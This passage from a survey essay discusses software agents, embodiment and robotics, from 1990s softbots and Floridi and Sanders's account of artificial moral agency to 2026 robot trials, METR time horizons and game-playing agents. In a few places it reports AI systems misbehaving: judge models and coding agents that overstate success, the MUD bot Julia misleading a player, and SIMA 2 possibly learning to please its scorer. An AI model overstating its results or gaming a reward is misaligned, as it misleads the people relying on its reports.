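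Etzioni and Weld give the example of finding the email address of a researcher, David McAllester. `netfind` could look up addresses, but it needed the person's institution or city. The softbot would search bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester, take his institution from the report and pass it to `netfind`. The planner worked out these steps from descriptions of what each service required and supplied, without a procedure written for the task. If a service was down, the planner looked for another way to get the address.

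A second example is the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Many AI and database systems of the time made the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not on record as false. A system with one Mitchell on record at CMU would conclude that there were no others and send the memos, possibly to the wrong person. The Internet Softbot instead ran a command that listed every Mitchell at CMU, asked the user to choose only if there were several, and recorded that it had the complete list.

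Without the words "at CMU", the softbot might have had to search the whole Internet for Mitchells. It therefore estimated how much work a search would take before starting one, and if the search would take too much, it asked the user for a workplace, a city or a field of interest. Etzioni and Weld wanted it to weigh the effort of finding things out against the nuisance of "pestering the human with questions". Designers of unsupervised agents face a similar choice, but they should also consider the harm a mistake could do. Sending a confidential memo to the wrong Mitchell takes little computing time, but it discloses the memo to someone who shouldn't see it.

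The project also did well commercially. Netbot, a company that used softbot technology, became part of the Internet firm Excite in 1997. This supports the claim that agents can do useful work in software, which few people would now dispute, but it does not settle whether such agents have anything that should be called a body.

### Embodiment without a physical body

In *On Bots and Bacteria*, Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues (1999) asked what is special about the relationship between a body and the world. Their answer is a more exact version of the loosest meaning of embodiment that Ziemke later listed. A system $X$ is embodied in an environment $E$ if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can perturb the state of the other. What $X$ is made of matters only so far as it affects this relationship, so a metal arm and a file command both count as ways to perturb an environment.

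The definition draws on "structural coupling", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work is also a source of the enactive view. Quick and colleagues kept the coupling but dropped the requirement that the system keep itself alive, which an enactive theorist would consider the important part.

Their model was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that finds food without being able to sense which direction the food is in. It can swim smoothly (called "running") or tumble, which turns it to face a random direction. Processes inside the cell trigger tumbles. When receptors on its surface detect a nutrient, they inhibit those processes, so the bacterium runs for longer. Another process acts on the receptors to promote tumbling again, even where food is plentiful, which helps the bacterium keep responding to differences in nutrient concentration. It can follow nutrient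 gradients over five orders of magnitude of concentration.

Quick and colleagues built Phenomorph, a program that does something comparable on the Web. It contains a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and change according to a simple rule. Keywords chosen by the user take the place of nutrients. A page that contains them stimulates the automaton, whose overall activity determines how likely Phenomorph is to run or tumble. It does both by following links.

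In this early experiment, Phenomorph responded differently to different pages without anyone having programmed each response, but it did not yet move towards pages rich in the keywords. Quick and colleagues planned to put the same automaton in a physical environment and compare the two, which would have been a better test of whether embodiment depends on what a thing is made of. It is also doubtful how well Phenomorph meets the second half of their definition. A bacterium uses up the food around it, while a program that reads a web page leaves at most an entry in the server's log. Rodney, which moved and compressed files, meets it more clearly.

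Quick and colleagues thought Stan Franklin had come closest to their view. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) holds that software without a physical body can be intelligent, but only if it is embodied, meaning that it is an autonomous agent coupled to its environment. Franklin's version of coupling is more demanding than theirs. The agent's design has to fit its environment well enough for the agent to sense what is relevant to its needs and act to meet them. The agent must also have drives, or built-in sources of motivation, and some way of selecting actions that serve them. Sumpy, the program that tidied a file system, had four drives wired into its code. Virtual Mattie, the seminar announcer, had about six, which were represented explicitly in its program.

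Franklin separates agents from instruments partly by requiring agents to have drives. A hammer moves a nail, but the carpenter is the one who acts. Similarly, a driver acts through a car, and the person who runs a payroll program acts through the program. A thermostat acts for itself because it keeps the temperature within a range without anyone using it at the time.

Franklin also has an answer to Brooks's worry that a program's symbols refer only to other symbols. He thinks the meanings of objects are grounded in an agent's own perceptions, whatever it perceives with. If Sumpy has a symbol for a file, the symbol connects to something outside Sumpy because `ls` lists the file and compressing it changes the disk. This works well for files but less well for a word like "glass" in the same program, since nothing Sumpy can sense or do is connected with glasses.

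### Floridi and Sanders on software as a source of harm

If software agents act in a real environment, they can presumably do real good and harm there. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to be able to say so without first deciding whether programs have minds. They describe an agent as a system with states and rules for moving between them, and give three criteria:

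- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- Autonomy: it can also change state without a stimulus. This is a much weaker requirement than choosing one's own actions towards a goal.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what an observer can see of it. Floridi and Sanders call a set of observable features a "level of abstraction". Their example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 and built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of roughly 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator makes each of Menace's moves by drawing a bead at random from the right box. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move that Menace made. The operator doubles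 those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win, and eventually Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond and make its own moves, but sees no evidence that it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who can see into the boxes finds only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is neither adaptive nor an agent.

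The same would apply to a coding agent whose harness keeps notes from earlier tasks. A user sees it get better at working on their code, while an engineer who can read the notes and the harness sees a fixed model receiving a longer prompt. Floridi and Sanders think the user's level is often appropriate, because people who use commercial software usually cannot inspect it.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, each looking after a hospital patient. Both respond to the patient's condition, make their own decisions and revise their procedures. H kills the patient and W cures the patient. One is a human being and the other is a program, but nothing in the description reveals which. They conclude that anyone who accepts the description should count both as moral agents.

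Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which means being the source of a good or bad outcome, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions. They therefore do not conclude that the program deserves blame. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, is accountable for saving lives but not responsible for it, because to the dog the search is a game. The distinction follows from their earlier work on harm in computer networks. Philosophers traditionally divided evil into moral evil, which people cause, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argued that autonomous software had produced cases that fit neither category.

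In some cases they would measure an agent's morality. Designers choose a function of the agent's observable features and set a limit on its value, and the agent counts as good as long as it stays within that limit. For a program that filters email, the function could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. People still have to set the limit, and the measure covers only what they thought to observe. The softbot that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents would score perfectly if disk space were the only observable.

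### Whether these definitions admit too much

Critics usually object that definitions like these include things nobody would call embodied or an agent. Ziemke's granite outcrop, for example, satisfies Quick and colleagues' definition. Quick and colleagues reply that embodiment comes in degrees, and they suggest measuring it by the complexity of the whole interaction, which would depend partly on how much can pass between system and environment. A rock in the wind would presumably score very low and a bacterium much higher. This is a reasonable answer, but it remains a suggestion until somebody settles on a measure and applies it to real systems. If embodiment does come in degrees, saying only that a program "is embodied" is also much less informative.

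Floridi and Sanders can exclude the outcrop more easily, because an observer who films a rock for thirty seconds sees it do nothing. They admit that the rock would count as interactive if the observer watched long enough to see it erode, but it would still have to meet the other two criteria. They deny that letting the answer depend on the observer means anything can be called an agent, because people can compare levels of abstraction and prefer one that explains more or fits the evidence better.

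Their criteria are in some ways stricter than Franklin and Graesser's. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature but never changes its own rules, so it doesn't qualify as an agent. A simple virus that copies itself by a fixed procedure would seem to fail for the same reason, which is awkward for a theory meant to identify sources of harm in computer networks.

The philosopher Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, gives a counterexample in the other direction. An octopus's tentacle appears to meet all three criteria, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle itself determines where to bend, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. A tentacle responds to what it touches, moves without instructions from the brain and stores patterns of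 movement that the animal has probably learned.

Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus tentacle on its own lacks "functional unity", the ability to both generate and pursue goals. An observer can describe the tentacle's movement as fetching food only because the octopus has a mouth to eat it. Without the rest of the octopus, the same movement might be just twitching. He thinks current AI systems lack functional unity too, because their goals come from designers and users. A self-driving car's software processes routes, but this counts as driving only because a person wants to get somewhere.

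One might object that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of running a ship, and sailors are certainly agents. Figà-Talamanca answers that an observer can recognize a single sailor's actions as intentional without understanding the whole voyage, which is not true of a compass. Today's software agents seem to fall between the sailor and the compass. Someone who watched a coding agent run a test, read the error, change a line and rerun the test could easily see what it was trying to do, even without knowing who had asked for it. The goal would still have come from somebody else, so the example weakens his argument about interpretation more than his argument about where goals come from.

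A defender of Floridi and Sanders could also say that artificial agents are a different kind of agent from natural ones. Figà-Talamanca objects that this stretches the word until it loses its meaning, and proposes a new category instead. He would call AI systems "scaffolds", parts of the environment that people use to do things, although these scaffolds respond to their users and make it hard to tell who has acted. Laukyte, of Carlos III University in Madrid, keeps the word "agent" but requires an agent to reason as well as interact intelligently with other agents, which would exclude tentacles and thermostats, but also viruses.

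Another worry is that calling a program a moral agent excuses its makers too easily. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues this using Floridi and Sanders's own method. A program may seem to its user to make its own decisions. To its designer, a program that follows a table it cannot modify is only doing what the table specifies, so it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Responsibility is harder to assign when a program can rewrite its own instructions, because the designer may be unable to foresee what it will do. Floridi and Sanders would add that large programs are built by many teams and reuse components of uncertain origin, so there may be no single designer to hold responsible.

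Brey (2014) avoids the argument over the word "agent" by calling technological artefacts "moral factors", things that affect the moral outcome of an arrangement without being moral agents. This seems to be enough for most questions of safety. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that people can re-engineer a harmful program without punishing it.

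## What changes when an agent acts on physical things

Brooks thought that an agent had to deal with physical things, and Etzioni answered that files and networks were real enough. A third view is that software agents and robots work in much the same way, but software offers far easier conditions. This view has gained support since OpenAI's 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can write software and control a robot arm. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a paper from November 2026, gives the fullest version, describing four conditions that help software agents but often don't hold for robots, and three constraints that the physical world adds.

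The view explains a good deal, but its main comparison is between a robot and a coding agent in a sandbox. Many software agents work on live networks, where their actions immediately affect other people, so they lack several of the advantages a sandboxed agent has over a robot.

### How a language model moves a robot

A foundation model is too slow to drive motors itself. A robot's lowest-level controller runs 50 to 1,000 times a second, while Astra took about 19 seconds per decision in one set of tests and about 40 in another. Engineers therefore divide the work into layers, much like those of Helix 02. The model and its harness choose each step and check whether it worked, separate skills such as a grasping program carry it out, and a local controller at the bottom keeps the robot balanced while the model computes the next step. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds a monitor that watches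 for events that can't wait, such as a person walking into the robot's workspace, and can stop the robot without input from the model.

Astra can also work without the middle layer. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra looked at the scene, identified the current stage of the task and submitted one to three seconds of movement. A separate program carried out the movement before Astra looked again. Codex uses the same loop on a programmer's computer, with typed commands instead of short movements.

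Another arrangement puts Astra in charge of a faster model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested this on RoboDojo, a set of simulated handling tasks, using π0.5, which learned from robot recordings to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. On its own, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9 per cent of attempts. Having Astra set subgoals for π0.5 to carry out did not improve the rate, which was 5.8 per cent. When Astra instead reviewed the movements π0.5 proposed, four at a time, and could change or reject them before the robot moved, success rose to 25.8 per cent. When Astra controlled the robot directly, it succeeded in 15.6 per cent of attempts.

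The same team ran Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations or any training on those robots. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm, and failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts on three robots. The trials were few, but the results fit Brooks's claim that dexterity depends on touch. Astra also relied on people to write down each robot's limits and camera positions. With one pair of multi-fingered hands, it failed three out of three grasps, then succeeded in three out of three after someone wrote basic grasping movements for it.

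One trial showed how much general reasoning can help. Astra was using a two-armed robot to put a flower in a vase, but the wrist camera on the arm holding the flower didn't show the mouth of the vase. Astra moved the other arm until its camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Robots that learn from demonstrations have little chance to learn this, because the people who record the demonstrations watch with their own eyes and rarely move a camera.

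### What carries over from software

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that several practices from software agents apply unchanged to robots. An agent should check the effect of each action before relying on it. A separate component should judge the work, because models tend to mark it as complete too early. Tools need exact descriptions of their inputs and expected effects. The harness should keep records outside the limited text the model can take in, and engineers should package skills so agents can reuse them.

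Suppose a robot is fetching a blue cup, and its grasping skill reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The hand moved correctly but missed the cup. A checker must establish whether the skill accepted the request, whether it finished, whether the cup is in the hand, and whether this is the cup the user wanted. Rodney, the softbot of the early 1990s, also had to deal with commands that ran successfully without achieving their purpose, but it could usually find out by issuing another command.

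Reusable skills transfer less well than the rest. In one benchmark the paper reports, restricting agents to prepared skills raised the success rate of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, from 11 to 63 per cent, but lowered Astra's from 92 to 61 per cent. When Astra could choose whether to use each skill, its success rate rose to 85 per cent. Prepared skills seem to help only when they are better than what the model can work out alone.

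### Four conditions that favour software agents

According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, these practices produce reliable results in software because software happens to satisfy four conditions:

- The agent reads and acts in a form that its model already handles. Files and logs are text, and so are commands.
- Other programs can check the outcome. A set of tests passes or fails quickly and gives the same answer when somebody runs it again.
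- Data are abundant, because people have published code, manuals and discussions for decades.
- Environments are cheap. Engineers can copy a sandbox thousands of times, run the copies side by side and reset them.

Readable states and automatic checks help an agent at every step of a task. Abundant data and cheap environments help before anyone uses the agent, because they allow it to learn more and its developers to test it more widely.

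A robot has to estimate the state of its environment, whereas a coding agent can read it directly. A camera, for example, does not show weight, friction or the force of a grip. A robot's actions are also indirect. When it is instructed to move its hand five centimetres, the result depends on the controller, which direction the robot treats as forward, and how long the motors take to respond.

Checking outcomes is probably the hardest condition to replace. Many developers use AI models that interpret images to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these models are. They were almost always right when success depended on an object visibly moving, but did little better than guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model scored above 0.60 for balanced accuracy,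 which averages accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures; guessing scores 0.50. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success. Making them reason for longer did not help, and their wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

Astra made the same kind of mistake while doing the work itself. In a simulated task of hanging mugs on pegs, its camera showed a mug's handle overlapping a peg, and Astra concluded that the mug was hanging without checking that the peg went through the handle. The mug ended up on the table. For an unsupervised robot, a bias towards "success" is worse than random error, because a robot that wrongly believes it has finished stops looking for the problem. Software checks also have flaws, and coding agents praise their own work too readily, but a programmer can at least rerun the test.

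Robot data is scarce compared with code. An early OpenAI coding model learned from 54 million public code repositories that programmers had written for their own purposes. *DROID* (2024), a well-known collection of robot recordings, took 50 people on three continents twelve months to make. They recorded 76,000 attempts in 564 scenes, or about 350 hours. That is about 17 seconds per recording and seven hours per person over the year, so most of the effort must have gone into other work. The project's account mentions logistics, safety, hardware and labour.

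Data may matter less than they did, however. Astra scored 22.5 per cent on RoboDojo without any training on the benchmark's recordings, beating all 40 robot models publicly listed at the time. An earlier general model scored 0.9 per cent with the same controls. The comparison with the robot models is not entirely fair, because Astra received a written recipe for each task and they did not. Demonstrations also still help Astra, whose success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks rose from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent when it studied recordings beforehand. But *VICTR* found that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, apparently because Astra could already work out what an unfamiliar task required. General knowledge seems able to replace many recordings of what to do, but it can't so easily replace recordings of touch, because neither text nor video contains them.

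Robots only partly meet the condition that environments be easy to run many times. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once where the simulator is accurate, but simulators are less accurate for cloth, liquids and contact. When a real robot practises, a person or another program has to put everything back after each attempt.

### How far software agents have got

The best measure of what software agents achieve under these conditions is the 50 per cent time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

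According to METR (2026), the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than threefold a year. On a revised set of tasks, they doubled about every four months since 2023, or about eightfold a year. By 2026 the longest horizons exceeded ten hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, and METR cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

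A model with a ten-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, though it may work much faster than the person would. Horizons for 80 per cent success are several times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human standard is closer to a new employee or an outside contractor than to someone who knows the job well. An important task is not safe to leave to an unsupervised agent just because it is shorter than the agent's horizon.

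These horizons also come from software tasks with checkable results, so they describe software agents under favourable conditions. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks involve no physical things, which suggests that the lack of a quick, objective check holds agents back whatever they act on.

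An older comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found a similar result for agents that use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming, mathematics and science questions. If the horizon for those questions were 100 minutes, the horizon for computer use would be a task that takes a person between one and two and a half minutes. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the tasks in OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, as generally relevant to real work. They use programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome, and about a third of them involve several applications.

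METR warned that results from single benchmarks were noisy, and the figures date from July 2025, so they do not show how well agents use screens now. They still help decide between explanations. An agent that clicks on a screen has no more of a body than one that types commands. Its main disadvantage is that it must interpret an image instead of reading text, and this seems to have removed most of its horizon. That is good evidence for the third view, because a change in conditions within software greatly reduced the agent's ability.

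### A world that keeps moving

Robots lack some of these conditions and also face three constraints that a sandbox does not impose: their surroundings keep changing while they compute, they cannot roll back their errors, and their bodies wear and drift out of calibration.

Many simulators pause while the model computes, which hides how long it takes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra used an average of 55 minutes of computation on the RoboDojo benchmark, where the normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task. Computation therefore took roughly 40 to 400 times as long as the movement allowed. On a real humanoid, where nothing paused, deliberation took up about 90 per cent of each run, and a single handling trial lasted more than an hour.

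The team also built a simulated flat in which time kept running. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds late, and by then the egg had charred. The team concluded, "The model reasons as though the world waits for it." In another run, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then carried fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. A check at the end of the run would have missed this because the door was closed by then.

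These are only a few episodes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports stronger evidence from RT-Safe, a test of navigation in a simulated city. Eight models attempted the same hard routes with the world paused while they decided what to do and with it running. They completed about as many tasks either way, but they had 12.3 times as many collisions in the running world, and the share of attempts that succeeded safely fell from 19.8 to 0.7 per cent.

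People avoid this problem because reflexes handle whatever is urgent. A person's grip begins to tighten about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, long before any deliberate decision. Fast controllers and monitors give a robot something similar, but only for events that their designers anticipated. A controller can keep a humanoid upright while the model computes its next action, but it won't detect that an egg is about to burn. Decisions are slow because current models are slow, so this constraint should weaken as models get faster. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes judging models by how well they decide within a fixed deadline, so that they can't improve their scores by taking longer.

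### Errors that stay and bodies that drift

Coding agents make a lot of progress by trying again. If an edit breaks a program, the agent restores the earlier version and tries something else. Repeated attempts also helped Astra in simulation, where its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled when the researchers allowed it ten times as many steps.

Extra attempts helped only while the task could still be completed. In one simulated task, a cup fell over and its contents spilled. Astra set the cup upright and kept pouring, but it could not recover the spilled liquid, and the run ended with most of the extra steps unused. On real robots, when a gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth, a safety system stopped the arm and usually ended the trial. Extra attempts, which did the most to raise Astra's scores in simulation, were therefore much less useful on real robots.

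Robots also change physically while they work. During repeated grasps, the finger joints of one robot's hand stalled under load, heating the hand to 62 °C. The only protection was a temperature limit Astra had set for itself, which interrupted the attempt. On another robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes matter. It kept the tasks the same and disturbed only the robot and its setup, in eleven ways including twisting a camera, miscalibrating the arm, slowing the controller and wearing down the gripper's pads. Each disturbance had five levels of severity, and each model made 500 attempts under every combination of disturbance, level and task set. Pooled over eight robot models, success was as follows:

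| Severity of the disturbance | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Level 1 | 91.4% |
| Level 2 | 84.5% |
| Level 3 | 76.7% |
| Level 4 | 59.1% |
| Level 5 | 50.9% |

The fall from 93.2 to 50.9 per cent reflects faults more severe than ordinary wear. At level 5, a camera might have twisted by 25 degrees, or the robot's base might have moved 15 centimetres and turned. At level 1, which is closer to everyday drift, the models lost less than two percentage points. The tests took place in simulation with one fault at a time, while an old robot may have several at once. They also used specialised robot models, so the results do not show how a general model such as Astra would perform.

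More worryingly, safety engineers can't assume that a robot that copes with visible changes will also cope with faults its cameras don't show. Cui and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one with extra training on altered camera views. That version coped better when the cameras moved but no better when the arm was miscalibrated. In a separate test, a two-centimetre error in the controller's estimate of the arm's position cut a model's success rate from 96 to 47 per cent.

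### From the sandbox to the live network

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* includes a table comparing a coding agent in a sandbox with a robot. This is the most favourable case for software. The paper acknowledges that agents using websites and ordinary programs also meet environments that change, hide information or do not allow them to undo their actions, and that these agents face milder forms of the constraints on time and errors. Adding them as a separate case shows how much the contrast with robots depends on which software agent is chosen.

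| | Coding agent in a sandbox | Software agent on a live network | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out the state | Reads files and logs directly | Reads what a service displays, but not what other people know or intend | Estimates from partial and noisy sensing |
| Checking the result | Reruns the tests | Gets a confirmation, which may not show the effect on anyone else | Interprets images and touch, often without a clear answer |
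| Practising | Uses copies that engineers can reset | Uses imitation sites and test accounts, but not the real users | Uses simulators, or real objects that someone has to put back |
| Waiting | Does no harm | Prices, files and other people's plans may change | Objects may fall, burn or collide within seconds |
| Undoing | Restores an earlier copy | Can restore some files, but cannot unsend a message | Cannot restore what it has broken or spilled |
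| Changes to the agent's own equipment | Happen when engineers choose | Happen when a service changes its pages or commands | Happen during the work, through heat and wear |

Etzioni's softbots already worked under the conditions in the middle column. On a university's UNIX system, other people renamed files while Rodney was planning, and Rodney could not have taken back a confidential memo sent to the wrong Mitchell. Software agents and robots therefore both face hidden information, outside change and irreversible actions nearly everywhere outside a sandbox.

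Some of the warnings about robots in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* apply almost unchanged to networks. If a robot sends a command and gets no reply in time, it should not assume that nothing happened, because repeating the command may carry out the action twice. Likewise, an agent that loses its connection while paying a bill should find out whether the payment went through before trying again.

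Engineers can make both software agents and robots more reliable by arranging their surroundings. On a network, a payment service can number each request and ignore duplicates, and a mail program can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them. These measures give a live network some of the advantages of a sandbox, and designers of unsupervised agents should use them wherever they can. Industrial arms are fast and precise in factories because people have fixed the position of every part in advance, which makes the state known and the outcome easy to check. This similarity supports the third view more than it supports a sharp division between software and machines.

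According to the paper, a changing body has no close counterpart in software. That is true of overheating motors, but less true of the disturbances that Cui and colleagues tested. The most damaging of these was moving the camera, and an agent that clicks on a screen faces a comparable problem when a website moves its buttons. Software changes are still easier to trace, because an engineer can often keep an old version of a program running or compare it with the new one, while a motor weakens gradually in the middle of a task, without a record of what changed.

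The clearest remaining difference is physical contact. Software agents do not need to sense weight, friction or force. Astra failed most often on tasks that depend on these, and models used as judges did little better than guess on them. Timing is also still a difference, though one of degree. A few seconds of thought rarely matter to someone waiting for an email, but a robot can hit a person in that time. Robots are also harder to test thoroughly before use, because each real trial needs a machine and often someone to watch it.

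The other differences between software agents and robots shrink considerably once the software agent leaves the sandbox. A high score in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave safely on a live network, much as a high score in a paused simulator is weak evidence that a robot will behave safely in a running world. RT-Safe could measure the gap between paused and running worlds because the people in its city were simulated. To measure the gap between a sandbox and a live network directly, researchers would have to let the agent make mistakes that affect real users, which sandboxes are meant to prevent.

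## Agents in virtual worlds

A virtual world is a persistent simulated place, often shared with people, in which an agent acts through a simulated character. The agent is software, but it has a kind of body, a location, and obstacles between it and its goal. Such agents help to separate having a body from being able to do irreversible damage, which usually go together in robots. An agent in a private copy of a game has a body but can't do such damage, though it may be able to in a game that thousands of people share.

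### Julia and its human company

The multi-user worlds of the early 1990s, called MUDs, were text-only. Players typed commands to walk between rooms, talk to each other and build things, and they read descriptions of what happened. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, a program that began logging in to these worlds in January 1990. Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected over the network as any player would, reading the same text and sending the same commands. In *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, Foner (1993) treats Julia as a model of what an agent should be.

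Julia explored the world and recorded how the rooms connected. On one MUD it had visited 1,605 rooms and could tell a lost player the way to most of them. It also carried messages, at one point 144 for 98 players. When a recipient logged in, Julia usually walked to their room to deliver the message, because walking let it check that its map was still correct. It waited a second or two between moves to avoid overloading the server. If a player attacked it, it refused to talk to them for days unless they paid it about a hundred pennies in the game's currency.

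Julia looked for particular strings of characters in what a player typed and picked one of several prepared replies, using a limited record of what had just been said. When nothing matched, it often talked about ice hockey. This simple method misled a player whom Mauldin called Barry, who spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to start a relationship with Julia. Barry asked repeatedly how it could answer so fast. On the last day of the log he was still asking other players whether it was real, and one of them told him that it was all macros.

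Other players did a lot to prevent this. When Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student, first met Julia, about half the players she met in two or three hours warned her that it was a program. Julia also stored what people said and quoted it to anyone who asked. Misleading Barry and repeating people's remarks both affected real people, and neither required Julia to touch any object in the simulated world.

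Foner remarks that software with no hardware can be a "robot" inside a simulated world, since everything else there is simulated too. This is true from the other players' point of view. Rodney, the UNIX softbot, also had a location, its current directory, but people could not go there and encounter it.

### Agents that play through commands and code

A character's body mattered more in three-dimensional worlds. *Gamebots* (Adobbati, Marshall and colleagues, 2001) described a system that let software agents join people in the shooting game Unreal Tournament. About ten times a second, the server sent each agent a list of everything in its character's view, with positions, instead of pictures. It sent extra messages when the character bumped into a wall or heard a noise. The agents could not directly sense walls or floors, so they had to work out the layout from marked points that the server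 labelled as reachable or not.

Agents in Gamebots acted through commands such as `RUNTO`, which turned the character towards a target and moved it there. The server steered the character and predicted where a moving target would be. Adobbati and colleagues had to add errors to the agents' aim, because the original agents had perfect accuracy. A character had some of a body's limitations, since it could fall off a ledge or have its view blocked, but the server already handled most of the perception and movement that Brooks considered the hard part.

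In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities built Voyager, an agent that used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Voyager read the state of the game as text. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the character was carrying and what was nearby, then wrote a short program to carry it out. Voyager ran the program and added any errors and messages from the game to the prompt so that GPT-4 could correct the program. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, Voyager saved the program in a library with a description and could reuse it later in a longer program. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents of its kind. GPT-4 itself did not change, so everything Voyager learned was in the library, where a person could read it.

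The same approach had gone much further by October 2026, when four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model finished Minecraft by killing its final enemy, the Ender Dragon, after 27 hours of play. According to Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, the agents did not see the screen or press any keys. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that they wrote 2,783 programs and used an estimated $520 worth of model input and output. Dent (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, says they shared tips, threats and mistakes with each other. They played on the Easy setting and died 605 times, about once per agent every eleven minutes.

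### Agents that see the screen and press keys

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays games using images of the screen. The agent writes text that a simple program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* compares it with Voyager because both put a general model in charge of playing, but SIMA 2 has no access to the game's internal data. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" when discussing SIMA 2 in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

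SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model with further training. It first learned from recordings of people playing. In some of these, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. The recordings contained no reasoning, so a larger Gemini model added reasoning to a selection of them. SIMA 2 then practised on tasks whose results a program could check.

The team tested it in three ways. In research worlds, a program read the result from the world's internal state. Commercial games don't usually expose their state, so a program looked for text on the screen, such as a message that the player had picked something up. For tasks that no program could check, five people each watched and judged a video. Some tests also required the agent to stop acting once it had finished, to show that it could detect when a task was complete.

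In the worlds it had trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players, though it was still weak at combat. Gemini models without the extra training succeeded in only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the tasks checked by a program. The SIMA Team concluded that skilled action does not emerge from training on language and images alone. Astra's results on robots less than a year later suggest that this conclusion was too strong, although Astra took far longer to make each decision than a real-time game allows.

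Two games that SIMA 2 had never trained in, Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, were a harder test. In Minecraft it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while its predecessor completed two. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts in roughly 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent in ASKA. The team warns against reading much into the comparison with people. People tended to fail by running out of time, and SIMA 2 by searching in the wrong places.

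SIMA 2 also practised ASKA by itself. One Gemini model set it tasks, another watched the videos and scored them from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players. These scores are somewhat suspect because the model that scored the final attempts also supplied the rewards during training, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scored highly. Better evidence comes from a separate run in which people gave the instructions. After practising, SIMA 2 got much further through the game and built a shelter within an hour, which the original version could not do.

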